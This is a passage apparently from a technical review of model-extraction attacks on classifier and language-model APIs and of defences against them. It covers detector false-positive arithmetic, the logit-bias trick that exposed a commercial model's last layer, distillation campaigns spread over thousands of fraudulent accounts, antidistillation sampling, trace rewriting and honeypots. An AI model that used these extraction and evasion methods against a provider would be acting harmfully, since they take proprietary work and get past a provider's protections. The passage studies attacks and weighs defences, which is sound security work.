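Wen and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 6% and a loss of less than 2% in the API's accuracy. Their detailed results show losses of 1.3 to 1.6 points on three datasets, but 3.0 points on NCI1, a collection of chemical compounds.

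### Results with scores and with labels

The next table shows surrogate accuracy without and with each defence. All results are for CIFAR-10 except GraphRP's, which Wen and colleagues tested on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules. The attacks differ between rows, so each defended figure is best compared with the undefended one beside it.

| Defence | What raises suspicion | Trained on scores | Trained on labels |
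|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive misinformation | A low top score | 87.4% → 83.2% | 83.8% → 82.1% |
| Ensemble of Diverse Models | Unfamiliar inputs | 87.1% → 68.5% | Not reported |
| MISLEADER | Nothing | 87.4% → 40.7% | 84.7% → 71.0% |
| D-ADD | Recent queries unlike the training data | 87.1% → 12.4% | 89.0% → 10.2% |
| QUEEN | Wide coverage of a class, or distance from its centre | 87.4% → 10.0% | 83.8% → 81.2% |
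| GraphRP | Unusual graph structure | 76.5% → 60.3% | 73.5% → 57.2% |

The figures for adaptive misinformation come from *QUEEN* and those for the diverse ensemble from *D-ADD*, both papers that propose competing defences. In the *QUEEN* test, the API lost 2.6 points under adaptive misinformation, more than a surrogate trained on labels did.

QUEEN makes a surrogate trained on the returned scores no better than guessing, but it barely affects one trained on the labels. In a related test, the API reversed the scores for no more than about a tenth of the queries, and the alterations outside the circle preserve the label. The best attack on QUEEN, a partial Bayes recovery, produced a copy with 84.2% accuracy, only 3.2 points below the best copy of the undefended API. The API's own accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

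D-ADD works equally well in both columns because a random label contains no information about the true one. No recovery method can help, so an informed imitator has to avoid detection instead. MISLEADER and GraphRP also keep some of their effect when the API returns only labels.

### Ten imitators among 10,000 accounts

Good detection rates can be misleading when imitators are rare. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 10,000 accounts belong to imitators, and that a detector catches 90% of imitators and wrongly flags 5% of honest accounts. It flags

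0.90 × 10 = 9 imitators and 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500 honest customers.

If a service has about 10,000 honest accounts and its detector catches 9 imitators, a false-positive rate of 6%, GraphRP's reported limit, would also flag about 600 honest accounts. Fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts would then be imitators. For half of them to be imitators, the detector could wrongly flag only 9 honest accounts, a false-positive rate of 0.09%.

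D-ADD can run with a false-positive rate much lower than 5%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the API's accuracy by 0.37 points. A random label is right only 1% of the time, so returning one for a wrongly flagged query lowers expected accuracy on that query by about 74 points. This suggests that the API flagged about 0.5% of honest queries. At the same rate across accounts, it would flag 50 honest customers to catch at most 10 imitators. Repeated checks would increase the number of honest customers flagged, since an account that went through 100 independent checks, each with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 39% chance of at least one.

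Under a ban, the 500 customers would lose the service but would know it. D-ADD would instead give them random labels, adaptive misinformation would give them wrong labels whenever the model's confidence was low, and QUEEN might give them correct labels with false scores.

A ban could cost the online shop in the earlier example less than random labels would. Its 100 payments cost $21.70 in checks and expected fraud with true scores, and $59.70 if it checked nothing. With random labels, the API would call about half of the payments fraudulent. Checking those would cost $250, and fraud among the rest would cost about $30 on average, bringing the total to $280. The shop would probably notice so many alarms, but a customer sorting animal photographs into a hundred classes might take longer to notice that the labels were wrong.

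### Do imitators' inputs look different?

Mei and colleagues tested an imitator who mixed 5,000 suitable images, taken from CIFAR-10, into a larger set of unrelated photographs. The surrogate reached 89.4% accuracy without a defence and 27.5% with D-ADD. A surrogate trained on the 5,000 suitable images alone reached 70.5%. Mei and colleagues count this as a success because the unrelated photographs made the surrogate worse. But an informed imitator would leave out those photographs and send only the 5,000 images that look like a customer's.

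They also argue that someone with enough suitable data has no need to copy a model. But that data may lack labels, and without a model to copy, the imitator would have to pay people to produce them. Unlabelled photographs of common objects are easy to find, and imitators used them to make good copies in the CINIC-10 and MixMatch experiments described earlier. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably have flagged few of these photographs.

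The assumption held up better for graph networks in a limited test. When 10% of the imitator's MUTAG queries came from the provider's private data, the surrogate's accuracy under GraphRP rose from 60.3% to 63.6%. Wen and colleagues also trained a generator to imitate the structure of honest graphs, and the surrogate reached 61.5% with it. They argue that the eigenvalues are hard to forge without the training data, but an imitator with a large collection of similar molecules would not need to forge them.

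An imitator can also evade a detector that relies on account history by spreading queries across many accounts. D-ADD fills each new account's record with training examples so that an honest customer's first few queries do not trigger it, but this helps an imitator's new accounts in the same way. If each account could send ten queries before the detector flagged it, 50,000 queries would take 5,000 accounts. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point to the cost of opening thousands of accounts. QUEEN has the same weakness, and its developers suggest detecting shared IP addresses. Extra accounts do not help against adaptive misinformation or GraphRP, which judge each query alone, but those defences can't use the account history that made D-ADD so accurate.

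The assumption can also fail for honest customers. A shop that expands into a new country, or a clinic with a different brand of scanner, sends inputs that differ from the training data. To allow for this, Mei and colleagues tried moving each query's features towards the centres of the classes to which the model gives high probabilities, and then measuring the distance. They used STL-10, another collection of photographs, to represent honest customers of the CIFAR-10 classifier. When the threshold flagged 5% of these customers' queries, D-ADD missed 3 to 6% of the imitator's queries, while the top-score detector missed about 58%.

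This shows that the two kinds of query can be separated, but not how many unusual customers a real provider would flag. The test measured performance at a threshold that let 95% of the unusual queries through. A provider would set its threshold on ordinary test data and might not know that the unusual customers existed.

An average false-positive rate can hide this. Suppose 500 of the 9,990 honest accounts come from a new market, and the detector wrongly flags 43% of them but only 3% of the others. It flags 215 accounts from the new market and 285 from the rest, which is still only about 5% of all honest accounts. People from groups that were rare in the training data could be affected in the same way, for example if a skin-disease classifier were less sure about darker skin. The experiments above did not compare groups of people, so the size of this effect is unknown. A provider could measure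 it by calculating the false-positive rate for each market or group before turning the defence on.

### Silence, notice and slower service

An informed imitator can easily detect random answers by opening a new account, repeating five photographs and comparing the labels. With ten classes, five random labels would all match the earlier ones only once in 100,000 tries. This weakens the main argument for altering answers silently, which is that an imitator who knows about the flag will move to another account. Silent alteration therefore works best against careless imitators and customers who have no reason to test the service. It also risks the kind of backlash that Anthropic faced over Claude Fable 5.

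Notifying flagged customers lets those wrongly flagged appeal, but reviewing appeals takes staff time. If each review took half an hour, 509 flagged accounts would take about 255 hours, or more than six weeks for one full-time employee. A second automatic check with the same error rates would reduce the list to about 8 imitators and 25 honest customers, if its errors were independent of the first check's. Another test for unfamiliar inputs would probably flag the same unusual customers again, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the customer's business records or stated purpose.

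During the review, the provider can keep returning true answers but limit how many the account receives. *QUEEN* describes a related method by Dziedzic and colleagues, which makes users solve computational puzzles that take longer the more queries they send. Honest customers lose time, but the answers they get are as accurate as before.

The limit has to be low to be useful. At 500 queries a day, an imitator under review for two weeks would collect 7,000 true labels, and 5,000 were enough for 82% fidelity in the CINIC-10 experiment. At 50 a day, the imitator would get only 700, but a shop with thousands of daily payments could not use the service for most of them. A provider could offer such a customer a higher limit for verifying its identity, which would also make opening thousands of accounts more expensive for an imitator.

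## Language-model APIs: token probabilities and text

A language model is also a classifier. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). As with other classifiers, the provider chooses how much of the scores to reveal, but does so for each token instead of once per query.

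Suppose a model continuing the sentence "The animal in the photograph is a" gives "fox" a probability of 0.60, "dog" 0.30 and "cat" 0.10.

| What the API returns | For this token | Equivalent for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All next-token probabilities | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Full scores |
| Top two log-probabilities | fox −0.51, dog −1.20 | Scores for the top two classes |
| Text | usually "fox", sometimes "dog" or "cat" | A hard label drawn at random |

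A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. Text differs slightly from the hard labels in earlier sections because the API usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities. The temperature must be close to zero for it to always return the most likely token.

### What an imitator learns from text

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe much the same method as for classifiers. The surrogate is often a smaller model that can already write. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the standard loss is

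−Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where q is the surrogate's probability for each token given everything before it. This is the cross-entropy for hard labels, added up over the whole answer.

Random sampling helps the imitator. A single sampled "fox" has the same effect on the surrogate as a hard label. But over many samples, 60% will be "fox", 30% "dog" and 10% "cat", so the slopes of the loss average out to exactly those that the full probabilities give, and the surrogate moves in the same direction on average. An API that always returned "fox" would not reveal these proportions.

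Each answer also contains many labels, one for each token. A choice among 100,000 tokens can carry up to 16.6 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for ten classes. Most tokens carry much less because the words before them make them easy to guess. Still, the answer may include a full solution to a problem, with steps that the surrogate would not have produced on its own.

The surrogate can learn partly from the API's text and partly from its own attempts at problems. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared training on another model's answers with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. Training on the answers first and then using reinforcement learning worked best. The answers increased the range of problems that a surrogate could solve at least once in many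 attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably.

### How log-probabilities exposed part of a model

In March 2024, two groups showed that log-probabilities could reveal some of a commercial model's internal structure. A language model's last layer uses a fixed table of weights to turn an internal list of h numbers into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden dimension, h, is usually a few thousand, far smaller than the vocabulary, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

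When h = 1 and the table holds 2 for "fox", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", every prompt produces a multiple of these numbers, such as (2, 1, −1) or (6, 3, −3). After seeing one answer, an outsider can calculate the dog and cat logits in any later answer from its fox logit. When h = 4,096, the outsider needs 4,096 independent answers before they can calculate the rest of a new answer's logits from some of them. The outsider can find h by counting the independent answers, and can use them to recover the table, apart from a transformation that the outsider can't determine from them.

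The APIs returned log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, but they also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a word. A customer could use this bias to push any token into the top few, then correct the returned log-probability for the bias. By repeating this with other tokens, the customer could collect log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

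Carlini and colleagues tested this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They recovered the entire last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the hidden dimension, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the entire last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI confirmed this dimension but asked them not to publish it.

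Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated for under $1,000 that the same model's hidden dimension is about 4,096. The estimate was partly a guess. They measured a value between 4,600 and 4,650 but chose 4,096 because designers usually pick powers of two and faulty answers would push the measurement up.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, it has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers, and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered, so an imitator who wants a working copy would do better to collect the text the model generates.

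OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The possible fixes all remove something that customers use:

- Removing the bias setting would stop the known attacks, but developers use it to control what the model writes. A list of banned tokens would preserve only part of this.
- Refusing requests that combine the bias setting with log-probabilities keeps both features but makes the attack about ten times as expensive.
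- Noise in the logits could prevent the attack if it were strong enough, but could also make the model less useful.

If an API withdraws log-probabilities but still lets customers bias tokens, they can find a token's logit by testing how much bias makes it come first. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the outputs of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $410 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them. This 40-fold increase is within the range that Tramèr and colleagues had found for simple classifiers eight years earlier.

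Log-probabilities can also reveal details of the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) simulated what an outsider could see through a standard API and predicted, better than chance, many details that the question had not asked about. The top 20 logits were enough. This suggests that some APIs still expose enough information to do this, but access depends on the provider and the model. Developers who rely on log-probabilities should check that a new model version returns them before switching to it.

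### What developers lose without log-probabilities

Suppose the online shop from earlier sections asks a language model to answer "fraudulent" or "legitimate" for each payment. With log-probabilities, one query gives the probability of "fraudulent". Without them, the shop can ask the same question n times and count the answers, which gives an estimate with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

Payment B has a fraud probability of 0.08, and the shop checks payments above 0.05. The shop needs about 330 queries to make the gap of 0.03 equal to two standard errors. Payment C, at 0.40, needs only about eight. Repeated sampling therefore takes few queries for clear cases and a great many near the threshold. It also fails if the API always returns the most likely token, and hundreds of near-identical questions may make an honest customer look like an imitator.

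Some evaluations require the probability of a particular text, for instance to compare how well two models predict a set of documents. Estimating this probability by sampling is impractical. If a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of one half, the passage would appear about once in a million samples.

Log-probabilities are less useful for spotting doubtful answers than they appear. A token's probability is not the probability that a statement is true, and an answer's probability can be split among many wordings. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final token also depends on the reasoning already written, so it can be near 1 even if a second attempt would lead to a different answer. Running the model ten times from scratch would reveal this doubt if, for example, only seven answers agreed, but it costs ten times as much. Asking the model to state its confidence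 adds almost nothing to the price, but the stated figure is also generated text and may not match how often the model is right.

Customers also lose a way to check on the provider. Finlayson and colleagues show that someone who collects full outputs can detect unannounced changes to a model. If the logits change but still fit the old last layer, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the logits no longer fit, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. The researchers argue that providers should see this as a benefit because it builds trust. Such a check would have been useful to the Claude customers who suspected an unannounced decline in quality in April 2026.

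### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use |
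| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of tools |

In this account, the campaigns collected written answers, not token probabilities. Assuming an average of 500 tokens per answer and counting each token as a label, they collected 8 billion labels. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others asked it to grade work against a list of criteria, so that the grades could guide another model's reinforcement learning. A grade is already a hard label with only a few possible values, so a provider can hardly return less information to customers who pay for grading.

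The campaigns also show how thinly an imitator can spread queries across accounts, with an average of about 670 exchanges each. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the imitators' requests with those of ordinary customers. Mei and colleagues had hoped that the cost of opening thousands of accounts would protect their detector.

Much of this depends on Anthropic's own claims. The company says it identified the three laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and reports from partners, but its post does not include the records, and Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. The post does not measure how much Claude's answers improved the other companies' models. If the account is accurate, though, three competitors thought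 text alone was worth a large and risky effort, which is indirect evidence of its value.

Javaheri and colleagues cite similar later claims in reports from Google, a second report from Anthropic, and a September 2026 advisory in which three US agencies accuse companies based in China of large-scale distillation. They also note that earlier accusations against DeepSeek drew a rebuttal before resurfacing.

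No major provider seems to have said publicly that it gives altered answers to suspected imitators. Anthropic comes closest, saying that it is developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Open refusals may already have had some effect. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Claude Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity questions reportedly defeated one competitor's attempt to copy its skills in that field. But those restrictions also apply to customers who aren't trying to copy the model.

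### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps are valuable training material. The GPT, Claude and Gemini APIs return a summary of the steps with the full answer. Customers can follow the main argument but cannot check each step, and imitators get much less text to train on.

Javaheri and colleagues tested how much protection hiding the full reasoning gives. They used a weak open model to expand the summaries and answers into full-length reasoning, which did not have to match the hidden original, and trained a 3-billion-parameter surrogate on the result. In a test with an open original model, whose true reasoning was available for comparison, the expanded summaries at first produced a weaker surrogate than the true reasoning did. After reinforcement learning, the surrogates performed essentially the same on the two harder mathematics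 benchmarks.

They found similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They tested only small surrogates and mathematical problems, so summaries might better protect a frontier model's work on long coding tasks. The researchers told the three providers about the results before publication.

They also doubt that a provider could solve the problem by leaving more out of its model's answers. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does an imitator. Removing steps harms both, and the mathematician can switch to a competitor.

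### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, leave the reasoning visible but try to make it bad training material. Their method influences the choice of each token as the model writes. ADS-C, described earlier, adapts this method for image classifiers, with classes in place of tokens. The API draws the next token with a probability proportional to

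exp(ln p / τ + λΔ),

where p is the model's probability for the token, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. As in ADS-C, Δ measures how much more likely the token becomes as a small stand-in model gets worse at a chosen task.

Suppose the next word could be "so", "then" or "but", with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and invented Δ values of −1, 0 and 3. At τ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40, so "but" goes from the least likely word to the most likely. In principle, a provider has more room to alter text than image labels without making the output wrong, because a language model can reach the same answer in many ways, while a photograph has only one right label.

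Researchers tested the defence on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. The defended model could still answer 70% of them correctly, while a surrogate trained on its reasoning performed worse than before training. Raising the temperature enough to harm the surrogate equally reduced the original model's accuracy to 20%. The provider's stand-in for the surrogate came from a different model family, so the provider did not need to know which model the imitator was training.

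Accuracy here depends only on the final answer, but the published examples show that the rest of the text can also suffer. At a setting with 82% accuracy, the reasoning was sound, but odd words appeared around the answer. At 71%, one solution began with a string of unrelated words and a statement that the model was not designed for such calculations, then solved the problem correctly. At 28%, long passages were broken words in a mix of English and Chinese. A student using the model as a mathematics tutor would hardly accept the solution at 71%, although it counts as correct.

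*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also found meaningless fragments and mixed languages in correct answers. It argues that a defence should be judged on the fluency of the reasoning too, and proposes a method that produces cleaner text.

The protection may not last either. Javaheri and colleagues trained a surrogate with half a billion parameters on reasoning altered at three strengths, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

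| Strength | Accuracy lost by the original model | Surrogate after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | almost as good as without the defence |
| Mild | 30% | almost as good as without the defence |
| High | 86% | still worse |

The losses in the second column are relative to the model's normal accuracy. The two weaker settings reduced the surrogate's accuracy at first, but nearly all of the difference disappeared with further training. Training on the altered reasoning even left the surrogate more accurate than reinforcement learning alone would have. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, and at that setting the original model gave mostly wrong answers. The researchers think customers would probably not accept even the 10% loss.

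### Rewriting the answer afterwards

Several newer methods let the model finish its reasoning and then rewrite it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) found that simply instructing a language model to do the rewriting made the text much less useful for training, while the accuracy of the served answers stayed the same or improved. The rewriting can also leave a statistical mark that shows up in surrogates trained on the text, which would help a provider prove copying.

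*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tries to change the form of the reasoning while keeping all its information. Human judges and similarity measures indicated that the content survived, and surrogate models with up to 32 billion parameters learned less from the reformulated traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential passages, so that the imitator is less likely to notice the changes.

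These methods harm readers less than antidistillation sampling does, but because they keep the content, an imitator could use another model to rewrite the text again, much as Javaheri and colleagues did with summaries. They point out that rephrasing text often removes patterns hidden in it. They also say that all the earlier tests they know of measured the surrogate before any reinforcement learning, so the published results may overstate the protection.

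*Hiding in Plain Sight* describes another idea, called LADS, in which answers to similar prompts from different accounts use the same random choices. An imitator with thousands of accounts should therefore get less variety than expected, while each customer sees ordinary answers. LADS would target the pattern of use that Anthropic described, though it depends on recognising which prompts are similar.

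### Knowledge honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy that attracts attackers and wastes their time. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes one made of true but nearly useless facts. For each field, Dai and Dong collected 1,500 topics, such as obsolete medical theories, and linked each to three others. The defence relies on the way some automated imitators choose their questions, which is to look for unfamiliar terms in each answer and ask about those next.

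The API gives each query a suspicion score based on its length, on words such as "define" and "explain", and on how many queries the session has already sent. If the score exceeds a threshold, the API adds a sentence mentioning a honeypot topic to its normal answer. If the imitator asks about that topic, the answer mentions three more. In a medical test with 200 queries, about 90% of the imitator's queries after detection were about honeypot topics.

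The original model was GPT-4.1, and the surrogate trained to imitate it had 8 billion parameters. With 500 queries, the honeypot reduced average agreement between the two on five medical, financial and legal benchmarks from 44.0% to 37.8%. An earlier method that altered the outputs reduced agreement only to 42.6% and made the service 2.1% less accurate for users. The honeypot worked best in medicine. Splitting the same 500 queries between sessions removed most of the benefit.

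| Sessions | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 points |
| 2 | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points |

The defence had almost no effect against an imitator who worked from a fixed list of questions and ignored the terms in the answers. In medicine, it also weakened with scale, lowering agreement by 11.3 points at 1,000 queries but by only 8.1 at 2,000, as the imitator began to run out of honeypot topics. Even the smallest campaign in Anthropic's account had 150,000 exchanges.

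Dai and Dong report no harm to ordinary users, because none of 8,242 normal test questions scored above the threshold of 0.6. But they seem to have scored these questions one at a time, which leaves out most of the suspicion that builds up over a session. In a separate test of heavy but legitimate use, 95% of scores were at or below 0.57, so some of the remaining 5% may have exceeded the threshold.

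A customer flagged by mistake would still get the normal answer, which is much better than a random label. But the extra sentence may claim that the subject of the question resembles the honeypot topic. The API picks that topic for its links to other decoys, even if it is unrelated to the question. A doctor who asks about a modern treatment could read that it has something in common with an unrelated, long-abandoned medical theory.
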